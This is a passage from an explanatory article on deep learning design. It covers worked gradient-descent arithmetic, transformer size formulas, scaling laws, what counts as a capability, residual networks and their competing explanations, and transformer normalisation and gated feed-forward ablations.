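# Stacking layers without a theory: how large neural networks are designed, and why their capabilities are hard to predict and explain

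## What designers choose and what training determines

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Chatbots, image generators and translation software run on such networks. Text or pictures go in as numbers, and the numbers that come out stand for the next word, a colour or a label. Engineers write the steps but don't choose most of the numbers the steps use. A training procedure sets those numbers by working through a large collection of examples and adjusting them slightly after each batch.

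*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that people specify when they design a neural network: the architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections; the data; the task, expressed as a number that training should reduce; and the rule for adjusting the network during training. They do not specify what the finished network will be able to do. The author of a tax program writes down the rules of the tax, but nobody at OpenAI wrote rules for translation or three-digit addition into GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which can do some of both after being trained only to continue text. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrowed from his colleague Chris Olah.

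### A network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose the task is to remove minus signs, so that both 2 and −2 should give 2. A designer might pick this network, where *x* is the input and max(0, …) means "replace a negative result with zero":

output = *v*₁ × max(0, *w*₁ × *x*) + *v*₂ × max(0, *w*₂ × *x*)

The four numbers *w*₁, *w*₂, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the network's parameters, the numbers that training sets. A layer is one step of the computation, which uses parameters to turn one list of numbers into another. Here the first layer turns *x* into two numbers, and the second turns those two into one. Depth is the number of layers in sequence, which is two here. Width is how many numbers a layer outputs, which is two for the first layer.

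The max(0, …) is the non-linearity. Without it, the formula simplifies to (*v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂) × *x*, a single multiplication, which cannot output 2 for inputs of both 2 and −2. In the same way, a hundred layers without a non-linearity would be equivalent to one layer, so stacking them would be pointless.

Training usually starts from random values. Suppose *w*₁ is 0.5, *w*₂ is −0.5, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both 1. For the input 2, the first layer computes 1 and −1, and the non-linearity turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 1 when it should be 2. The number that training reduces is called the loss. For a problem like this, it is often the square of the error, here (1 − 2)² = 1.

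The next thing to compute is the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes when that parameter rises a little. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 as the output rises. The output rises with *v*₁ at a rate of 1 (the number that *v*₁ multiplies) and with *w*₁ at a rate of 2 (*v*₁ times *x*), so the two gradients are −2 and −4. The other two parameters have a gradient of zero, because their branch of the network carries a zero. Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number, the learning rate:

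new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step looks like this.

| Parameter | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ | 0.5 | −4 | 0.9 |
| *w*₂ | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| *v*₁ | 1 | −2 | 1.2 |
| *v*₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output for 2 is now 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.16, and the loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.026. A second step, on the input −2, changes the other branch symmetrically, to −0.9 and 1.2. The network now drops the sign of any number and multiplies its size by 1.08. It gives 5.4 for −5, which was not a training input. The rule "drop the sign" appears nowhere in the program, although a person can work it out from the four final values.

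Whether this worked still depended on the designer's choices. A learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 would have raised the loss from 1 to 64 in the first step. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ had both started at 0.5, the network would have given the right answer for 2 and zero for −2, with a gradient of zero both times, so training could never have fixed the error. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and the network does not learn, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Anyone can work out beforehand what a bad setting will do to a network with four parameters, but when there are billions, engineers mostly try settings and keep what works. Simon and colleagues write that the methods of training came "largely through trial and error rather than first principles".

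### What stacking means in numbers

Large language models use the same kind of update, usually with refinements. Their loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Nearly all these models are transformers, which repeat one standard block many times. Each block has an attention part, which lets every position in the text draw on other positions, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. In a transformer, "layer" means the whole block.

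The size of such a network follows from two of the designer's choices. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the formula:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) explains where the 12 comes from. A grid of parameters that turns one list into another of the same width has width × width entries. Attention uses three such grids to prepare its inputs and a fourth to bring its result back into the main list. The feed-forward network conventionally stretches the list to four times its width and then shrinks it again, and each step uses as many parameters as four of these grids. That makes twelve grids per layer, so doubling the number of layers doubles the parameters, while doubling the width quadruples them.

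*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the dimensions of eight models of different sizes, so anyone can check the formula against them.

| Model | Layers | Width | Formula (billions) | Published size (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Small | 12 | 768 | 0.085 | 0.125 |
| GPT-3 XL | 24 | 2,048 | 1.21 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.44 | 6.7 |
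| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 173.9 | 175.0 |

The formula leaves out some minor terms and the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and every position in the text. If GPT-3 Small used the 50,257-token vocabulary from Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, its table has about 40 million parameters, which accounts for the gap in the first row. The table is a negligible share of the largest model. The GPT-3 paper's entry for each model gives its name, its size and six settings: layers, width, two numbers that describe the attention part, batch size and learning rate. The designers made other decisions, above all about data, but nobody chose any of the 175 billion parameters individually.

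In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, how a given number of parameters was divided between depth and width had little effect on the loss. A network of 6 layers and width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and width 1,600, at roughly the same size. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, deviated far from the trend relating loss to size. Designers could therefore choose a less than ideal shape without raising the loss much, so a network's success is weak evidence that they had a good reason for choosing its shape.

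Size mattered a great deal more, and in a regular way. A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor of its own. Kaplan and colleagues found one between the number of parameters *N* and the loss, for networks with ample data and training:

loss = (constant / *N*)^0.076

Each doubling of *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the network grows from one million parameters to two or from 500 million to a billion. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The relation is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend to larger networks. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law to networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters, without deriving it from anything more basic. They noted that it must flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero.

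### What counts as a capability

The loss is an average over all kinds of text. A fall of 5% could come from slightly better guesses at common words everywhere or from a large gain on some rare kind of passage. People who buy, use or regulate these systems care instead about whether a system can do particular tasks, such as translating a contract or finding a security flaw. From here on, a capability means a kind of task that a trained system can do under stated test conditions.

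The conditions belong in the definition because nobody observes a capability directly. As the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out, researchers see what a system does in particular contexts and generalise from that. What it does depends partly on the tools it can use, so a model with a calculator has different arithmetic abilities from the same model without one. The follow-up report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that success depends heavily on which examples the testers pick and how they word the request. Failure may therefore only mean that nobody has yet asked in the right way, but repeated success on new problems is good evidence that a capability is there.

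A benchmark score is also distinct from a capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking them, and a score of 80% on an arithmetic benchmark could mean that the model gets every addition right and every long division wrong, or that it gets one in five questions of every kind wrong. For this reason, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats the score as a noisy total and locates a capability in a stable pattern of results over groups of questions that share the same conditions. On this view, a single wrong answer can't show that a capability is missing, because the question may be ambiguous or the marking software may have misread the reply.

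Finally, researchers distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensity. A model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing tests of propensity often mix the two up when the test situations differ in difficulty, because a model that lacks the skill for a harmful act looks the same as one that has the skill but doesn't use it.

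### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of large networks tend to join up three claims:

- Designers choose architectures and settings with little theory to guide them.
- The capabilities that result surprise the people who built the system.
- Nobody can predict those capabilities, or explain them.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim about design, and later cases are relevant to the claim about surprise. These two claims do not imply the much stronger claim that prediction and explanation are out of reach.

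*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed, states that the capabilities of the most advanced models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They may be hard to predict, but that doesn't follow from a lack of understanding alone. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why loss falls with size, yet their formula gave definite figures for networks of different sizes. An explanation can also come later. Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning will get its theory too, citing the fact that engineers built working steam engines before thermodynamics existed.

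Surprise at a capability is weak evidence for a different reason. People may have been surprised only because nobody had tried to forecast it. To show that a capability was unpredictable, someone would have to show that a serious attempt to forecast it, using the smaller models and data available at the time, would have failed. The power law does not show that capabilities are predictable either, because it forecasts the loss and not performance on tasks. Experiments would have to determine whether forecasts of loss can be extended to capabilities.

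The difficulty is the amount of information, not a lack of access to it. The people who train a network can record every parameter, intermediate result and gradient at every step, and Simon and colleagues conclude that the central obstacle is "complexity" and not "opacity". Companies keep much of this information from outsiders, which is a problem for independent researchers. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the company's own models "inscrutable" even to their developers, who have the full record. The minus-sign network produces only four numbers per step, and a patient reader can see what they do. A network of a billion parameters, trained for the 250,000 steps that were standard in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, would produce 250 trillion unlabeled parameter values.

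Evidence on prediction and explanation therefore has to come from particular networks. Ten cases from 2015 to 2026 supply it here, and each faces the same four questions:

1. What did the designers know beforehand, from theory or from earlier experiments?
2. What surprised them?
3. Could anyone have forecast it with the information available at the time?
4. Has anyone explained it since?

A forecast is most convincing when it is recorded before the result is known, because a curve fitted afterwards can be made to match almost anything. Beyond describing the result, an explanation should predict what would happen if someone changed or removed part of the network, so that an experiment can prove it wrong.

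## Residual networks: how 152 layers became trainable

The earliest of the ten cases comes from image recognition. In the early 2010s researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million for training. The leading entries were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of parameters, called filters, across the picture, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge is. AlexNet, from 2012, had fewer than ten layers, and VGG, from 2014, had up to 19. By early 2015 the best results came from networks with 16 to 30 layers. Deeper networks seemed to do better, so the obvious next step was to add more layers.

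Engineers already knew that vanishing and exploding gradients made deep networks hard to train. The gradient for an early layer is a product with roughly one factor for each later layer. If every factor is 0.9, fifty layers shrink the gradient to about 0.5% of its size, and if every factor is 1.1, they multiply it by about 117. By 2015 engineers had two remedies. They could choose the scale of the random starting values so that the typical factor was close to 1, and they could use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs over each batch of examples to a standard average and spread. With both, they could train networks of a few dozen layers.

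### Worse on the training data

Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research used both remedies when training "plain" networks, in which each layer simply follows the one before. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. A plain network with 56 layers still made more errors on the test pictures than one with 20 (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*).

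The 56-layer network did worse than the 20-layer one even on the training examples, so overfitting does not explain the gap. An overfitted network fits accidental details of its training examples, which makes it do well on them and badly on new ones. With 110 layers the error exceeded 60%. The same thing happened on ImageNet, where a 34-layer plain network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. Training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem. He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

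The 56-layer network's higher error is odd because a deeper network can always match a shallower one. Copying the trained 20-layer network's parameters and adding 36 layers that pass on their input unchanged gives a 56-layer network with exactly the same error. So the deeper network had settings as good as the shallower one's, but gradient descent was failing to find any.

### Adding the input back

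The remedy was to group the layers into blocks of two or three and add each block's input to its output:

output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of numbers entering the block and *F*(*x*) is what the layers inside compute. The path that carries *x* around these layers is the residual connection, also called a shortcut or skip connection. The layers now have to produce only the change to *x*, rather than the whole output.

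The benefit is easiest to see when a block should pass its input on unchanged. The small network from the previous section computes *v*₁ × max(0, *w*₁ × *x*) + *v*₂ × max(0, *w*₂ × *x*). For this to equal *x* for every *x*, it needs weights such as *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = −1, *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = −1, and a small error in any of them makes the output differ from *x*. With a residual connection, *v*₁ and *v*₂ only need to be zero, because *F*(*x*) is then zero and the output, *F*(*x*) + *x*, is *x*.

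*Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates* (2016) points out, however, that training starts from random parameters, not zeros, so even a residual block's parameters have to change before it passes its input through unchanged.

The connection adds no parameters and almost no computation, so the experiment could compare plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters. The table shows the share of ImageNet validation images for which each network's top prediction was wrong.

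| Layers | Plain network, error (%) | Residual network, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |
| 50 | – | 22.85 |
| 101 | – | 21.75 |
| 152 | – | 21.43 |

At 18 layers, the connections made almost no difference to the final error, although the residual network trained faster. Without the connections, the 34-layer network had a higher error than the 18-layer one, but adding them to both networks reversed this. The three deepest networks use three-layer blocks, and a few of their connections include learned parameters where the list of numbers changes size. The 152-layer network needed 11.3 billion multiply-and-add operations per picture, compared with 19.6 billion for the 19-layer VGG. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest, with the right label missing from its top five guesses for 3.57% of the test pictures.

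On CIFAR-10, where training is cheap, He and colleagues pushed much further.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 8.75 |
| 32 | 0.46 | 7.51 |
| 44 | 0.66 | 7.17 |
| 56 | 0.85 | 6.97 |
| 110 | 1.7 | 6.43 |
| 1,202 | 19.4 | 7.93 |

The 6.43% is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%. The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but did worse on the test pictures than the 110-layer one. This time He and colleagues blamed overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters is a lot for 50,000 training pictures. Depth alone can't have been the problem, because a redesigned network of 1,001 layers reached 4.62% a few months later.

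### The designers' hypothesis

He and colleagues hypothesized in their 2015 paper that residual networks worked because learning a change to the input is easier than learning the whole output, at least when the best output is close to the input. As support, they measured layer outputs in trained networks. These were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. This fits the idea that the layers make many small corrections, but it doesn't establish that small corrections are why training succeeded.

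Kaiming He and his colleagues also argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, and they checked that the gradients had not vanished. They conjectured that deep plain networks might instead learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason for later work.

Their own follow-up gave a more exact account. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, applied the formula block after block. The output of a deep residual network is then the original input plus the sum of all the changes, whereas a plain network multiplies its way through the layers. The gradient splits in the same way:

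gradient at an early block = gradient at the end × (1 + a term from the blocks in between)

Because of the 1 in each block's derivative, part of the gradient reaches every block at full strength. If each residual connection carried *x*/2 instead of *x*, this part would halve at every block, shrinking to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size over 54 blocks. The network should train badly as a result.

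Altering the skip connections raised the error. The standard 110-layer network had a 6.61% error on CIFAR-10. When *x*, the input carried by the skip connection, was halved, training failed, which He and colleagues defined as an error above 20%. Halving both *x* and *F*(*x*), the output of the block's layers, gave an error of 12.35%. Putting a small learned layer on each connection gave 12.22%. That layer could in principle have learned to copy its input, so the modified network could represent everything the original could, and the higher error came from difficulty in training. A learned gate on the connection gave 12.86% when it started half open and 6.91% when it started almost fully open.

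This is good evidence that an undisturbed path matters. It is less clear that the lack of one explains the degradation problem, because the gradients in the plain networks had not vanished.

### Short paths

A rival explanation starts from the same formula. At each block the signal can go through the layers or around them, so three blocks offer eight routes from input to output, and 54 blocks offer about 18 quadrillion. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) proposed treating the network as a collection of these paths, similar to a group of separate networks whose outputs are combined.

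They tested this by damaging trained networks. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 110-layer residual network usually made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the picture. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks, which leaves about one path in a thousand, raised the error to around 20%, and deleting twenty severely reduced performance. Shuffling the blocks also reduced performance gradually.

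A committee and a chain of small corrections would both degrade gradually like this, so the deletion results can't be used to choose between them. The chain is a plausible description because He and colleagues had already found that each block changes the signal only slightly.

The gradient measurements are better evidence about training. Veit and colleagues sampled single paths through a trained network and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They combined this with the number of paths of each length and calculated that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch, so it learned almost entirely through short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, but the difference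 was not statistically significant. On this account, gradients still vanish along long paths, and residual connections help by providing short ones.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a network of only 14 layers, with ten parallel sets of layers in each block. It had as many parameters as the 110-layer network and a 6.42% error, so width can replace a good deal of depth, at least on CIFAR-10. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argued that the committee's members are mostly less than half as deep as the network at first and get deeper during training. If so, short paths may explain the start of training better than they explain what the finished network does. They also don't explain why 152 layers beat 34. Veit and colleagues acknowledged this tension and called depth "still an open research question".

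### Shattered gradients

Even if the gradients in plain networks were of normal size, something else may have been wrong with them. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) tested whether similar inputs produce similar gradients. They built toy networks that turn one number into another, with 200 units in each layer, and fed them 256 evenly spaced inputs before any training. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients changed erratically from one input to the next.

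That is bad for gradient descent, because each step uses the average gradient over a batch, and unrelated gradients mostly cancel. Under simplifying assumptions about which units respond to which inputs, Balduzzi and colleagues proved how fast the similarity disappears with the number of layers *L*:

- plain network: correlation = 1/2^*L*
- residual network with batch normalisation: correlation roughly proportional to 1/√*L*

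For a plain network of 50 layers, the correlation is below 10⁻¹⁵. For a residual network of 100 layers, it is about 0.1, or 0.7 if *F*(*x*) is first multiplied by 0.1.

They then removed the shattering without adding residual connections. Their "looks linear" starting values pair each max(0, *x*) with a max(0, −*x*) and give the two opposite weights, so that at first the layer only multiplies its input by a grid of numbers. The copying example above uses the same trick. As training changes the weights, they stop being exact opposites and the layer becomes non-linear. With these starting values, networks of up to 198 layers trained about as well as residual networks, while plain networks with ordinary starting values got steadily worse with depth.

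An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it changed two things at once. The new starting values were also orthogonal, meaning that each layer initially preserves the length of any list of numbers it receives, and this by itself helps deep networks train. The proofs apply only before training starts, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen after that. They described shattering as a large part of the problem, which allows for other causes.

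### Smoother loss surfaces

The loss can also be pictured as a landscape, where each point is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted slices of this landscape. They took a trained network, picked two random directions in which to change its parameters, and calculated the loss at each point of a grid. They scaled the directions to the size of each filter. In these networks, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 doesn't change the output, but without scaling, the plots for the two equivalent networks would look different.

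At 20 layers, the slices looked smooth with or without residual connections. At 56 layers, the plain network's surface was chaotic, with large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the minimum. With residual connections, the 110-layer slice looked much like the 20-layer one. The errors on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

| Layers | With residual connections: training / test error (%) | Without: training / test error (%) |
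|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 / 7.37 | 0.56 / 8.18 |
| 56 | 0.05 / 5.89 | 0.70 / 10.83 |
| 110 | 0.04 / 5.79 | 8.73 / 16.44 |

The plain 56-layer result comes from a run with a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1, which worked well for the other networks in the first two rows, its training error was 6.49%. So part of the degradation at that depth came from the learning rate, though even at 0.01 the training error was slightly higher than the plain 20-layer network's.

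A two-dimensional plot of a loss surface with hundreds of thousands of dimensions can mislead. Li and colleagues warned of this and checked the curvature in the full space, which agreed with the plots. The more serious limitation is that a smooth surface is more a description of easy training than a cause of it. The plots don't show what about residual connections makes the surface smooth. Residual connections also aren't the only way to get a smooth surface, since the plots showed no chaos for 56-layer plain networks with two to eight times as many filters.

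### Ten thousand layers without residual connections

All these explanations came after the fact. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) instead calculated which plain convolutional networks should train, and then trained them.

Their theory follows signals through a network with random parameters. When layers are very wide, the random details average out, and what happens depends on a few settings such as the spread of the starting values. The key quantity, χ, is the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared size of a small change in its input. If χ is below 1, differences between inputs fade from layer to layer and gradients vanish. If it is above 1, differences grow and gradients explode. Just below 1, a signal fades over a typical depth of

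depth = −1 / log(χ)

which is about 100 layers for χ = 0.99. At exactly 1 it can travel any distance. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on handwritten digits, with many different starting spreads, and the limit of what would train closely followed a curve at six times the calculated depth.

An average of 1 is not enough for extremely deep networks, because some directions can still stretch while others shrink. Orthogonal starting values scale all directions equally. A 4,000-layer network that started with them reached 95% accuracy on the digits in 10,000 steps, while one that started with ordinary random values of the same spread was still below 60% after 90,000.

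Very deep networks with orthogonal starting values still had a problem on CIFAR-10. They classified every training picture correctly but did worse on test pictures as depth increased. According to the theory, this happened because each layer averaged over neighbouring positions, so thousands of layers blurred away the spatial detail. Xiao and colleagues therefore put all of each filter's starting weight at its centre. Plain networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers then all learned in about the same number of passes through the data, and the deepest classified 99% of the digits and 82% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

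So residual connections are not necessary for training very deep networks, and a theory of signals at the start of training can predict, in some detail, which networks will train. But the networks without residual connections were less accurate. An 82% score is an 18% error, against 4.62% for the 1,001-layer residual network. The comparison is not like for like, because Xiao and colleagues shrank the pictures early to save computation, used a different non-linearity and left out standard aids such as lowering the learning rate. A 50-layer version without the early shrinking reached 89.9%. Even among their own networks, though, test accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. They took this as a sign that residual connections lead to better solutions as well as making training possible, but their experiments did not test this directly.

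### Where the explanation stands

There is still no single accepted explanation of why residual connections help. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (July 2026) lists three existing explanations without choosing among them: the ease of copying, the short paths, and the view that the network approximates a differential equation, with each block taking one small step.

Recent proofs mostly concern trainability and hold under specific conditions. *ANCRe* (2026) reviews results on networks without non-linearities, which are easier to analyze mathematically. Training these networks can slow down exponentially with depth, and residual connections reduce the slowdown, much as He and colleagues conjectured for real networks in 2015. *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks* (2026) proves that the connections bring a network's long-run rates of growth and decay closer to those of a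 network that only copies its input, assuming that the signal stabilizes with depth and that the layers' parameters are independent random draws. In *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), extra depth improves trainability provided that no block shrinks the signal in any direction.

These accounts are more compatible than their names suggest. A block that changes its input only slightly nearly copies it, and gradients passing through a long chain of such blocks neither explode nor vanish. The same property plausibly keeps the gradients of similar inputs similar and the loss surface smooth. This explains fairly well why deep residual networks can be trained, but nobody has an equally good explanation for why the deeper ones were more accurate on new images.

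In 2015 He and colleagues had an argument that good deep networks existed, and they knew that numerical analysts had long used residuals to solve equations faster. They could not calculate whether gradient descent would find such a network. Surprisingly, it did, at 152 layers and then at 1,202. Part of the theory needed to predict this already existed. Balduzzi and colleagues recount that earlier work had shown that orthogonal starting weights make networks without non-linearities trainable at any depth. This result was extended to convolutional networks only in 2018. Even the extension would not have let anyone predict the 21.43% error at 152 layers, or that a network with 1,202 layers would test worse than one with 110.

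The designers wanted a network that labels pictures and got a better one, so the surprise also did not involve an unexpected capability. Other engineers used the method without waiting for an explanation. Residual connections soon became a standard part of the transformer, although researchers have recently proposed replacements for them in language models.

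## The transformer layer: a design settled by trial

The transformer began as a machine-translation system. Most translation networks before it were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one token at a time and updated a running summary after each one. Each update depended on the previous one, so a computer couldn't process the whole sentence at once. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and relied on attention, which handles all positions in parallel.

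The team, mostly at Google, could justify this choice before running any experiments. A recurrent layer needs as many sequential steps as there are tokens, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. Attention also connects distant words directly instead of through every word in between, which should make long-range dependencies easier to learn. These arguments don't determine the number of layers, their width or the exact form of each part.

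### One layer, step by step

Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the standard 2017 model. Attention multiplies the list by three learned grids to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, the layer compares its query with the key of every position:

score = (query · key) / √*d*

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

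Suppose the text is "the dog barked", with one token per word, and the query at "barked" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The query has four components, so √*d* is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

The output at "barked" is about (3.3, 9.1), with the largest contribution from "dog".

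Without the division by √*d*, "dog" would get a weight of 0.87. In the 2017 model, whose queries have 64 entries, unscaled results typically differ by 8 or more. A gap of 8 gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of another. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" such extremes make the gradients too small.

The model runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own grids, and another grid combines the heads' results. A language model also gives every later token a weight of zero, since otherwise it could look up the token it is supposed to predict. Because the formula ignores word order, the designers added a list of numbers to each token's input to represent its position.

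The feed-forward network comes next. It is a larger version of the minus-sign network, with 2,048 numbers in the middle, and it uses the same parameters at every position. Attention and the feed-forward network each have a residual connection around them. After each addition, layer normalisation shifts and rescales the list to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so (2, 4, 6, 8) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). It then applies a learned scale and shift.

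The 2017 model used one stack of six such layers to read the source sentence and another of six to write the translation. GPT-style language models use only one stack.

### What the 2017 ablations tested

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part and measures the effect. Vaswani and colleagues varied their standard model and measured how well each version translated English to German. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. These are some of their results.

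| Version | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 6 layers, width 512, 8 heads | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 1 head | 5.29 | 24.9 |
| 16 heads | 4.91 | 25.8 |
| 32 heads | 5.01 | 25.4 |
| Queries and keys of 16 entries | 5.16 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers | 6.11 | 23.7 |
| 8 layers | 4.88 | 25.5 |
| Width 1,024 | 4.66 | 26.0 |
| Feed-forward middle of 4,096 | 4.75 | 26.2 |
| Learned position numbers | 4.92 | 25.7 |

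The first comparison of attention heads holds the amount of computation fixed, so it is good evidence that several heads work better than one, but poor evidence for choosing exactly eight, since sixteen did just as well. The designers had used fixed sine waves to represent position, hoping the model would work on longer sentences than those in its training data, but learned numbers worked equally well in this test.

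Some of these differences may be noise, since the table doesn't report the spread between repeated runs. The table also includes no version without residual connections or normalisation. The eight-layer model predicted tokens better than the standard one but translated slightly worse.

### Moving the normalisation

The 2017 layer normalises after each residual addition, an arrangement called post-norm. Later designers moved the step inside the residual connection, which gives pre-norm:

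post-norm: output = LayerNorm(*x* + *F*(*x*))

pre-norm: output = *x* + *F*(LayerNorm(*x*))

Pre-norm restores the undisturbed path that had mattered so much in He and colleagues' image networks. Several teams adopted it in 2018 and 2019 because deeper transformers were hard to train. By 2021 every current implementation had switched, according to Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*

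The analysis came after the first switches. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, started from the known problem that post-norm transformers need a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. On a German-to-English task, a post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU with a warm-up of 4,000 steps and 8.45 without one. With a 500-step warm-up, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at double that rate.

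Xiong and colleagues calculated how large the gradients are before training begins. To make this tractable, they assumed a single head that weights all positions equally. For the last feed-forward network in a stack of *L* layers of width *d*, they proved upper limits that grow in proportion to these quantities:

- post-norm: *d* × √(ln *d*)
- pre-norm: *d* × √(ln *d* / *L*)

In a pre-norm network, each layer adds to the main path without rescaling it, so the numbers on the path grow. A single normalisation at the end shrinks both these numbers and the gradients by the same factor. In a post-norm network, nothing offsets the large gradients near the output, so big early steps can make training fail. Measurements on networks with 6 to 14 layers per stack were consistent with this explanation. The post-norm gradient stayed around 1.6 at every depth, while the pre-norm gradient fell with depth.

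If this account is right, pre-norm models should not need a warm-up. Xiong and colleagues trained one without it, and the model again reached about 34 BLEU, as the account predicts. This model needed nine passes through the data to get roughly as far as the post-norm model did in fifteen.

After nine years, it is still an open question which arrangement produces the better network. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that post-norm usually wins if training succeeds. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that with pre-norm, the numbers on the main path can grow exponentially from layer to layer, which can destabilise deep models. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes a third arrangement, used in the open models Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which normalises both the input and the output of each part. Each part then adds a roughly constant amount of variance, so growth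 is closer to linear. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) argues for returning to post-norm, the original order.

### Gates and divine benevolence

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, later tried changing the feed-forward network. The usual version has two grids with a cut-off at zero between them. His versions, called gated linear units (GLUs), add a third grid and multiply its results by those of the first, entry by entry. If the first grid gives 2 and the new one gives −3, an ordinary unit outputs 2 and a gated one outputs −6. If the first grid gives −1, both output zero. The best-known version, SwiGLU, replaces the sharp cut-off at zero with a smooth curve.

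To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, reduced the middle of the network from 3,072 numbers to 2,048, so that the three smaller grids had exactly as many parameters as the two larger ones. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text.

| Feed-forward network | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Standard, sharp cut-off | 1.677 |
| Smooth curve, no gate | 1.683 |
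| Gate with no cut-off or curve | 1.648 |
| Gate with sharp cut-off | 1.645 |
| Gate with smooth curve (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |

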